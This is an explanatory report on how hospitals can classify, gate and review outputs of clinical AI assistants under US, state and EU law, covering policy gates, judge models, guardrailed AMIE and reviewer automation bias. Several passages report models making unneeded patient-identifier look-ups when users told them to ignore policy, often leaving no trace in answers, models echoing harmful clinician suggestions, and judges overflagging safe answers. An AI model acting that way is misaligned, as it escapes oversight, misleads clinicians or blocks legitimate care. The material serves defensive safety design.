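The head of obstetrics has therefore asked for two things that the law may treat differently. Urgent advice about a pregnant woman with a confirmed blood pressure reading of 165/112 would almost certainly be a device function, but advice about mild chronic hypertension at a routine antenatal visit might not be.

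### Why a review label doesn't settle the matter

Software can fall under device law even if a clinician approves everything it produces, as FDA's examples show. Software that uses scans to create a radiotherapy plan "for review by an HCP" (a health care professional) is a device because it analyses images and produces a specific treatment directive. A sepsis alert is also a device, even though a professional decides how to respond to it.

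A less obvious example is software that gives a clinician a ranked list of authorised treatments for depression. The decision isn't urgent, and the clinician can see which facts from the patient's record the software used. FDA still counts the software as a device because the clinician can't read the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or see which studies best matched the patient. Requiring a psychiatrist to approve every list wouldn't change that classification.

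Device status depends mainly on what the software does, what it is for and who receives its recommendations, while the hospital's class describes how the hospital uses the output. A clinician's approval may be excellent practice, but it can't make an image count as medical information or give a reviewer evidence that the developer has withheld.

The informational label is no safer. In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA considers scoring risk by what a function does and how much harm an error could cause. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision and acting autonomously. The potential harm can matter as much as the activity. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed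 strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA also suggests that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". The network reached much the same conclusion when it decided to classify an output by what a reader would do next if they believed it. But it can't yet cite FDA as authority for that rule, because FDA says its paper is neither draft nor final guidance and is taking comments until October 19.

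### Advice to patients

The exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, however good its explanations are. FDA's example is a program that calculates an insulin dose from a patient's meal, blood glucose and planned exercise. The rest of the exemption relies on a trained person who can check the basis for a recommendation and overrule it.

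Under separate policies, FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk patient software. Covington notes that earlier drafts of the decision-support guidance proposed similar leniency for certain patient tools, but that FDA left it out of both the 2022 and 2026 versions. Adding a disclaimer may not help either. Mondaq reports that FDA asks in the discussion paper whether "talk to your doctor" makes patient-facing information less directive.

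MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under FDA's purview, so a patient can ask one about her tablets at home. A hospital app built to give the same advice would be a device, because device law generally applies to products intended for a medical purpose. The network shouldn't treat the lack of FDA oversight for chatbots as a precedent for its own app.

### Outputs that state law blocks

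Some states go further and prohibit particular uses, whatever the quality of the software. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, for example, bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. The professional may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

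The Illinois statute is close to a policy gate itself. It allows appointment reminders without case-by-case approval, requires review of treatment plans, and blocks therapeutic conversation. A hospital in Illinois can't move therapeutic conversation into another class by showing that its chatbot performs well, because the prohibition has no exception for good results.

Other states have set different limits. Nevada's 2025 law restricts AI in mental and behavioural health care and bars companies from claiming that their systems can provide such care. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional when it doesn't. This rule could block a message for its wording alone, such as one signed "your care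 team" that no clinician has seen.

States can also loosen their rules, as Utah did for prescription renewals. If a network has clinics in several states, its gate therefore needs a field for the state. For telehealth, that is usually the state where the patient is, which may not be where the clinician is. Someone should recheck the list after each legislative session.

### The European position

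European device law covers more decision support than American law does. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is generally a device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment of disease in individual patients. The regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous device rules that software using a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses was a device. FDA lists drug interaction notices among its examples of software functions that are not devices.

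Most software that informs treatment decisions falls into class IIa or higher under the regulation, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. An AI system that is a medical device and needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients.

The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The deployer has duties of its own:

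- follow the developer's instructions for use
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use and notify the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk

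If a European hospital wrote only "a clinician approves it" in its policy, the entry would therefore be incomplete. The hospital would have to show that the clinician had the training to judge the output and the authority to refuse it.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission has also proposed changing how the AI Act applies to medical devices, so the 2028 date may change. The postponement doesn't suspend the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

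Expanding to a new specialty carries an extra legal risk in Europe. An organisation that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can take on the manufacturer's obligations, and the AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications. If the developer had certified the assistant only for non-pregnant adults, a European network that switched it on in antenatal clinics could become legally responsible for it as the manufacturer.

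### Three outputs from the blood pressure assistant

The network's policy classifies a proposal to raise the lisinopril dose as review-required. Under American law, the inputs are unlikely to make the assistant a device, and FDA's non-device examples include matching a patient's information to hypertension guidelines. However, the assistant makes only one proposal, and a patient whose blood pressure remains high on lisinopril could often take a higher dose or add a second drug, so FDA's leniency for cases with only one appropriate option may not apply. The developer could address this by showing a ranked list of options with the guideline passage and the relevant laboratory results. The list would also help the reviewer, who often has more than one appropriate option to consider. In the EU, the assistant would probably be a device whether it showed one proposal or a list.

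The draft letter to a patient is also review-required, and here the review step does matter legally because it affects who receives the recommendation. If a nurse gets the draft, corrects it and sends it, the function resembles FDA's non-device example of software that gathers care instructions to help a professional prepare discharge papers. If the assistant sends the same letter straight to the patient's phone, and the letter recommends a change in treatment, the function is a device. If nurses release letters in batches without opening them, it would be hard to argue that the software is advising professionals.

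For the patient with blood pressure of 190/125 and chest pain, withholding the assistant's drug advice causes no problem under device law, but sending the immediate alert might. FDA counts software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition and alerts a professional. Clinicians wrote the network's alert as a fixed message, but that makes no difference because the definition of a device doesn't depend on whether the software uses AI.

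The network has a reasonable defence if the message says only that the assistant can't answer and that the clinician should follow the emergency procedure, but a weaker one if the message names a likely diagnosis. Despite this uncertainty, the network should keep the alert, because the patient could die without it. It should word the alert plainly and ask its lawyers, or FDA, before the gate goes live.

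### Two readings of the 2026 guidance

Many lawyers who advise developers welcome the new guidance. The law firm Frier Levitt describes a common criticism that the old rule made developers add artificial options to their tools even where guidelines pointed to a single best path. This criticism is fair on clinical as well as commercial grounds, because a clinician who sees three antibiotics, two of them included only to satisfy a regulator, has more to read and is more likely to choose badly.

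The less favourable reading is that FDA has left more safety work to others. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) argues that developers under commercial pressure will decide when a single recommendation is justified, while liability returns to the physician. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software, but they also ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are particularly concerned about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

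Both readings are partly right, but the change is smaller than either suggests. Cooley and Covington each describe the guidance as mostly a continuation of the old policy. The second reading has more practical consequences for a hospital. When a function falls outside the device definition, or FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, the hospital can't assume FDA examined the evidence before sale. It has to get that evidence from the developer or produce it itself. This was already true of ranked lists, but a reviewer who sees only one recommendation has no alternatives on screen to compare it with.

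The hospital also can't assume that the developer will keep checking the product after the sale. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that continue to work well, but that in her experience this doesn't always happen. The network can require these checks in its contract. Its own hypertension lead, rather than the developer, should decide when the assistant may show a single option.

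## Enforcing the classes in software

The network's policy assigns each kind of output to a class. Software must apply that policy to thousands of outputs a month, usually within a few seconds because a clinician is waiting. It is safest to run this software outside the assistant, as a separate program that receives every output before anyone sees it.

Writing the policy into the assistant's instructions isn't reliable enough on its own, although it would take less work than enforcing it in software. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five language models clinical tasks that didn't require patients' names or other identifiers. Stricter instructions reduced unnecessary look-ups, but three of the five models still made some under the strictest instructions, mainly when a user claimed to have approval or told the model to ignore the policy.

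### One output, step by step

Suppose a nurse practitioner asks the assistant about a 38-year-old woman whose blood pressure is still 148/94 on 10 mg of lisinopril. The nurse practitioner mentions that the patient feels sick in the mornings and her period is late. The assistant proposes raising the dose to 20 mg, and the gate processes the proposal before it reaches the screen.

1. **Detect the specialty and population.** The gate takes the clinic, the diagnoses and the patient's age from the record, and a small classifier identifies the topic of the question. The record also contains a "not pregnant" entry from five weeks ago.
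2. **Check the approved intended use.** The approval covers non-pregnant adults with diagnosed high blood pressure in primary care. According to the record, this patient qualifies.
3. **Apply the fixed rules.** Any proposal to change a dose is review-required.
4. **Apply a model-based classifier.** A second language model compares the question and the proposal with the policy. It flags a possible pregnancy, which makes the output blocked.
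5. **Assign the strictest class found.** The rules returned review-required and the classifier returned blocked, so the output is blocked.
6. **Release, queue or withhold.** The gate withholds the proposal and shows a fixed message asking the nurse practitioner to confirm whether the patient is pregnant.
7. **Log the reason.** The log records the output, the result of each step, the patient facts that the gate used with their dates, and the versions of the policy, the assistant and the classifier.

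The gate applies the strictest class assigned to an output, so the classifier can tighten a decision made by the fixed rules but can't loosen it. The gate should also default to the stricter class if a step fails or takes too long, since a classifier being unavailable doesn't show that an output is safe.

Withholding the proposal doesn't make this patient safe, because she already takes a drug that can harm a fetus. The fixed message must also mention her current prescription, and a clinician must deal with it that day. If the pregnancy test is negative, the nurse practitioner can record the result and ask again, and the proposal will go to the ordinary review queue.

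The log should also list what the assistant looked up, because an auditor who reads only the final answers can miss unnecessary look-ups. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, between 48% and 93% of the unnecessary look-ups made under the strictest instructions, depending on the model, left no trace in the final answer.

### Checking the patient as well as the text

A gate that examined only the text would treat "raise lisinopril to 20 mg" the same way for every patient. The dose may suit a 45-year-old with healthy kidneys, but it could push potassium to a dangerous level in an 80-year-old whose kidneys are failing.

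*The Missing Layer* (2026), which proposes machine-readable specifications for AI oversight, gives an example for an assistant that suggests doses. Before any dosing recommendation, the software must check the patient's allergies and current medicines for contraindications. Every recommendation must cite an approved pharmacology source, and the software must treat free text in the chart as untrusted. The network would need to add pregnancy, age and kidney function to this check.

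The gate would also need a limit on how old each fact may be. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) distinguishes stable context, such as diagnoses and allergies, from recent events, messages and alerts, because clinical information goes out of date at different speeds. Pregnancy status and kidney function can change within weeks, but records often store them as if they were permanent. Each needs an expiry date, after which the gate should treat it as unknown. Software that treats an empty pregnancy field as "not pregnant" will eventually release advice that the policy is meant to block.

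Even a recent record can give the wrong reason for a visit. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, with patients who had booked urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. It excluded patients with known pregnancy or mental health complaints. Staff had screened everyone in advance, but 2 of the 114 patients who started turned out during the chat to meet an exclusion, one for pregnancy and one for a mental health complaint. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the chart didn't match what the patient wanted to discuss. The gate should therefore repeat its patient check whenever the conversation adds new information.

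The gate should show clinicians a question only when the answer could change the recommendation's class. Pregnancy, for example, matters for a lisinopril dose but not for a quotation from a guideline. If a pregnancy question appears every time for every woman under 55, clinicians will soon click "no" without thinking.

### Machine-readable rules

A committee usually writes its policy in a document, and a programmer then translates it into code. The two can diverge without anyone noticing. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file that both people and software can read. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, the object of the action, a condition and an effect. The three possible effects are allow, require escalation and deny, which correspond roughly to the network's three classes.

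One of Mavračić's examples is a card for an assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care. It includes these rules:

| Effect | What the assistant is trying to do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Suggest a triage category | Vital signs present, risk score below 0.6, confidence at least 0.8, no red-flag symptom |
| Require escalation | Suggest a triage category | A red-flag symptom, confidence below 0.8, a missing vital sign, or chest pain in a patient aged 65 or over |
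| Deny | Issue a diagnosis or prescription | Always |

Staff at a remote clinic can get an exception for up to 12 hours if two people approve it and someone records a callback reference. The card requires logs to be kept for a year and a review every 14 days. It sets targets of 15 minutes for the median handover to a clinician and 90% for the share of escalations that clinicians judge warranted. Triage without vital signs is an automatic failure, regardless of the patient's outcome.

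The rules in the table also show that a careful policy can contain overlaps and gaps. A 70-year-old with chest pain, complete vital signs, a low risk score and no recorded red flag satisfies both the allow rule and the escalation rule. A 50-year-old with a risk score of 0.7, complete vital signs, high confidence and no red flag satisfies neither. Mavračić prints only a selection of the rules, so the full card may cover both patients. The network's gate would handle them either way, because it applies the strictest matching rule and blocks any case that no rule matches.

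Mavračić also supplies a program that checks a card for missing sections, impossible dates and log fields that don't match the rules, so a hospital can refuse to install a card that fails. The program doesn't check whether the medical content is right, and would probably accept a risk threshold of 0.9 where the committee meant 0.6. The triage card is a sandbox example with illustrative thresholds that no clinic has tested.

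### Fixed rules, judge models and stated confidence

The triage card uses fixed rules, but one of its conditions is a confidence score. A gate can also use a second language model as a judge. These methods fail in different ways, so the network has to decide how much to trust each.

Fixed rules are predictable and fast, and a pharmacist can read them. They work well when the deciding fact is in a known field. Lee and colleagues compared three gates on the same proposed look-ups of patient identifiers, 1,356 of them unnecessary and 3,832 necessary. When the model that proposed the look-ups also screened them, it allowed 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. A different model allowed none of the unnecessary ones and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule made no errors, but it used the researchers' own labels for which tasks needed identifiers. A hospital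 rarely has such perfect labels, and deciding whether to look up a name is simpler than classifying clinical advice.

Rules fail when the deciding fact is missing, when somebody phrases a proposal in a way that nobody anticipated, or when the people who wrote them forgot to include a check. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted clinical errors into correct runs of AI agents working with health records, producing 416 faulty runs. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

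A judge model can detect a disguised proposal that no rule describes, but its reliability depends on the model used and the information it receives. Ghafouri's six judges were considerably more reliable when given the clinical evidence. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve their overall performance, and it lowered their detection of misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Combining the judges with a rule-based checker with the full record gave the best result, catching 97% of the inserted errors.

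Some judges flag far too many answers as unsafe. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a judge with clinicians on 120 answers. The judge caught every answer that most clinicians considered unsafe, but it flagged 44% of the answers while the clinicians flagged only 6.7%, so just 15% of its flags were correct. In another set, it disagreed with a second judge on 46 answers that clinicians could assess, and the clinicians agreed with the second judge on all 46.

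Judges can also miss the same errors as the assistant. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published uses, warns that a judge from the same model family as the assistant may give high marks to errors that neither model can detect. It also reports that judges mistake good presentation for good content and sometimes report flaws that don't exist. The network should choose a judge from another developer's family and test it separately before using it. In the two-step process described by Li and colleagues, the hospital first checks that the judge's ratings are reliable and rejects the judge if it fails any of these checks. The hospital then looks for unsafe patterns, such as bias against some patients or favouritism towards related models.

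The assistant's stated confidence is the weakest basis for a decision. A score of 0.8 is meaningful only if somebody has checked its calibration, and even a calibrated score can't account for a fact the assistant never received. If the record omits a pregnancy, the assistant may assign high confidence to a dose that would be suitable only if the patient weren't pregnant. It is also unclear whether the score refers to the advice or to its class. The assistant can assign high confidence to amlodipine as a good choice even though the proposal still needs review. If the network uses the score, it should do so only to assign a stricter class when confidence is low.

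Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest combining these methods without sending every doubtful case to a person. A core of fixed clinical rules still governs the system. Cheap models identify the topic, mid-priced models screen most of the outputs, and the most capable models examine only ambiguous or risky ones. Humans review cases that remain unresolved or carry high stakes. The extra layer is meant to keep a mediocre screening model's many false alarms from overloading reviewers.

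This is a proposed design, and the network should adopt only part of it. Tiered escalation can settle which class an output belongs to, but even the most expensive model can't replace the clinician who has to approve a review-required output. The paper's three levels of authority offer a way to introduce the gate's own classifier. At the first level, an AI component only flags problems. At the second, it makes recommendations that people review. At the third, which requires convincing evidence, it may take part directly in a few defined tasks. The network could start by logging the classifier's decisions without applying them, and let it change an output's class only after staff have checked those decisions.

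### Google's guardrailed AMIE

In simulated consultations, there has been one fairly thorough test of withholding advice until a physician approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE that takes a patient's history by text chat but may not give individual advice. The researchers define individual advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a test, drug, referral or lifestyle change, that is tailored to the patient.

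One part of the system conducts the conversation, and a separate guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the agent finds advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn to avoid long delays. After the chat, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps. A physician, who doesn't have to be present during the chat, reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

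In the study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor repeated the scenario with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had taken the history.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
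|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms on the scenario checklists, more than either group of clinicians did.

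The 90% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. No rater thought that g-AMIE had definitely given advice, so the remaining six consultations were doubtful cases. However, only one person rated each consultation, and the definition of advice is vague. In one chat, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The rater didn't count this as definite advice, although another clinician might reasonably call it a management recommendation. The network would have to decide in its policy whether such statements count as advice before it could measure how often the system gives it.

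The evidence for the guardrail agent has similar problems. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations, and all three agreed on 80% of them. The underlying model classified 96% of turns correctly when judged against labels from the two students who agreed most. The developers had tuned its instructions on these conversations, so the figure may overstate its accuracy. The figure also doesn't measure how many pieces of advice the model missed, and the model could miss advice in any of the roughly 13 turns in an average conversation.

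The comparison with clinicians also needs caution. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and physicians in particular learn to form and discuss diagnoses as they take a history. The patients were actors, the scenarios had known answers, and Google's parent company paid for the study. In interviews, the reviewing physicians said they wanted more options than sending the message or requesting a follow-up, such as calling the patient, ordering tests or sending an ambulance. A gate that can only queue an output for review would also offer too few options in an emergency.

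### Later studies with patients

Brodeur and colleagues moved AMIE from actors to real patients between April and November 2025, but they set a different limit on what it could show patients. AMIE showed them a list of possible diagnoses without prior approval, while a physician watched every chat live and could interrupt. The researchers stored AMIE's formal management plans without showing them to patients or their physicians. The supervising physicians never had to stop AMIE in 100 completed chats, but they spoke up in three, once to correct the date of an operation and twice to clarify something about possible emergencies. The list included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

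These results support further testing of AMIE under close supervision. They don't show that a gate could replace the supervisor, because the study had no comparison group and a physician was present throughout. The researchers also switched to a faster underlying model after 50 chats because of delays, which shows why the log needs to include the model version.

In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a larger trial with the American healthcare company Included Health, pending ethics approval. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described the trial as ongoing but gave no results.

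Included Health already runs a tiered gate that sorts patients' questions into standard, high-risk and emergency. Included Health (2026) reports that it gave its AI assistant to half of its patients for seven weeks, and that staff reviewed every clinical interaction daily. Unnecessary handoffs to a person for standard questions fell by 65%. This is the company's own summary. Without the number of high-risk questions that the assistant treated as standard, the fall in handoffs could reflect better sorting or just a looser gate. The company also concludes that testing before launch isn't enough, because it needed continuous human review to find gaps in the classification. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Included Health rolls out AI assistant for members with broad ambitions*, a member of the clinical team quickly calls any patient who mentions suicidal thoughts.

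### Counting misrouted outputs

Suppose the network's assistant produces 10,000 outputs a month. Under the policy, 7,000 are informational, 2,800 are review-required and 200 are blocked. The gate releases 1% of the review-required outputs as informational, sends 5% of the informational outputs to review, and lets 3% of the blocked outputs into the review queue. It makes no other errors.

| Class under the policy | Released | Sent to review | Withheld | Total |
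|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 6,650 | **350** | 0 | 7,000 |
| Review-required | **28** | 2,772 | 0 | 2,800 |
| Blocked | 0 | **6** | 194 | 200 |
| Total | 6,678 | 3,128 | 194 | 10,000 |

The gate misroutes 384 outputs, so its overall accuracy is 96.2%. Most of these errors are the 350 unnecessary reviews, which take up staff time and make the queue about 12% longer than it should be. The 28 released outputs are far more dangerous, because each could be a dose change that no clinician has approved. The six blocked outputs reach a clinician, but one who may not be qualified to judge them. How often reviewers catch such errors is a separate question.

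Overall accuracy weights all of these errors equally, so a committee that compared gates on accuracy alone could choose a more dangerous one. A gate that released all 200 blocked outputs and made no other mistake would score 98%, higher than the gate in the table. A gate that halved the unnecessary reviews to 175 but tripled the unreviewed releases to 84 would also score higher, at 97.4%.

The network should set a separate limit for each kind of error, with the strictest limits on outputs placed in too loose a class. *Sense and Sensitivity* takes a similar approach to triage advice, with one rate for harm and another for overburdening the health service. Overly strict classification also needs a limit because it adds unnecessary reviews. If the network's judge wrongly flagged 40% of informational outputs, it would add 2,800 reviews a month and double the queue. The overcautious judge wrongly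 flagged answers that clinicians considered safe at about that rate.

### Testing the gate on its own

The assistant and the gate can produce good results together even if the gate is faulty, because the gate has little to stop if the assistant rarely proposes anything dangerous. The network should therefore test the gate on its own, using a fixed set of outputs that clinicians have already classified.

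Most of the test set should be difficult cases. It should pair the same text with different patients, such as one who is pregnant, one who isn't and one whose status is unknown, and word the same proposal in several ways. Blocked outputs should make up far more of the set than the 2% they make up in live use, which would take six weeks to produce 300 of them. If the gate withholds all of 300 blocked test outputs, the network can be about 95% confident that the gate's true error rate on similar outputs is below 1%.

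Whoever chooses the test cases shouldn't use the gate's verdicts to do so, because a set built from outputs that the gate has flagged can't reveal what it misses. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* used the type of case and prompt, never the judge's label, to select 72 answers that were more likely to be unsafe. The judge that had missed nothing in the earlier set missed one of the eight unsafe answers in this one.

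The network should also test the software by deliberately causing faults. It can disconnect the laboratory feed, delete the pregnancy field, delay the classifier or supply last year's kidney results, then check that each output moves to a stricter class and that the software logs the right reason. Mavračić recommends running such stress tests against the same policy file that the live system uses, so that the test can't pass on rules the clinic doesn't use.

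After launch, staff need to keep sampling the outputs that the gate releases, since nobody else will review them. In the example, only 28 of the 6,678 released outputs (about 0.4%) are wrong. A random sample of 100 would contain none of them about two times in three, and the network would need to sample roughly 700 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The network will find more errors if it concentrates on released outputs that mention a drug or a dose, and it can use a smaller random sample to look for errors that nobody anticipated.

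## Making clinician review a working check

The network's gate sends about 3,100 outputs a month to clinicians for review. The policy assumes that reviewers will approve the sound ones and stop the harmful ones. A brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently. A reviewer may approve a bad recommendation because she lacks the information to judge it, or because she finds it persuasive even with all the information on her screen.

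### What a reviewer needs

Take a proposal to raise a patient's lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg. Approval of this proposal means little unless the reviewer has five things:

- **Source data:** the blood pressure readings, the potassium and kidney results with their dates, the medication list, the pregnancy status, and the question the requesting clinician typed
- **Reasons:** the guideline passage and the patient facts behind the proposal, both of which she can open and read
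- **Authority to refuse:** the power to reject or amend the proposal, or to call the patient, without asking a manager
- **Time:** enough minutes to read the data, and no target for reviews per hour that punishes her for reading it
- **Competence in the specialty:** enough experience of prescribing for this condition to notice what the proposal leaves out

The source data matter more than the reasons, because a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence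 of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. If the reviewer has to open three other screens to find a potassium result, she will probably accept the assistant's value without checking it.

### How physicians respond to wrong advice

Training in AI doesn't reliably protect physicians from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,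 compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

That figure averages over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it would average about 28 points on those. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted it. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline.

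A reviewer who can open the sources may still approve a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and judging whether its citations supported it. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI helped physicians correct 110 wrong answers, but they changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

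The citations help explain both kinds of change. When the AI was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Some physicians may have decided that the AI was right and then read the citations generously. Even so, linking to a source isn't enough to make review safe, and a reviewer should check whether the cited passage applies to the patient.

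Experience helps clinicians catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

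*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which specialists did much better. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. Pathologists look at the slide and form their own view of it, which may explain part of the difference. A reviewer who sees only the assistant's summary has no source material to check it against.

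Reviewers also reject correct advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues accepted correct advice in only 64% of the cases they had first got wrong. Simply telling reviewers to be more suspicious would stop more good proposals as well as more harmful ones.

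### When the clinician steers the model

When the assistant agrees with the requesting clinician, it may only be repeating what the clinician told it, so their agreement may falsely reassure a reviewer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested for such repetition with 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first received the case alone, then received it with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

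In one version, the clinician's list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of that gain was only copying from the list. In the adversarial version, the list omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. Performance fell by 5.4 points on average, but the drop varied widely. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while the most resistant configuration of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing.

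The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians had rated how much harm each bad next step could do. Of the steps that could have led to death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8%, GPT-5 with high reasoning 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11.1%. Newer models have since replaced most of these and may behave differently, but the differences between models are a good reason for the network to test the version it uses.

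If a nurse practitioner types, "I'm thinking of doubling her lisinopril. Does that make sense?" and the assistant agrees, the reviewer sees what looks like two opinions in favour, but the assistant may only be repeating the nurse practitioner's. The network can reduce this risk by having the assistant work from the record before it sees the clinician's idea, and by showing the reviewer the original question. It could also prompt clinicians to say when they are unsure. In the tests by Lopez and colleagues, explicit signals of uncertainty restored the accuracy that three models had lost to misleading input, while keeping the benefit of expert input.

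Another safeguard is to run the model several times and keep only the recommendations that recur. Across all the models, keeping only steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. Running every question 20 times would be slow and expensive, so the network would probably do this only for proposals to start or stop a drug.

### Penda Health's AI Consult

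The best evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the clinician's notes at several points in a visit and returns one of three colours:

- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
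- **Yellow** means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem and opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician makes every final decision and can leave a red alert unresolved.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits after Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

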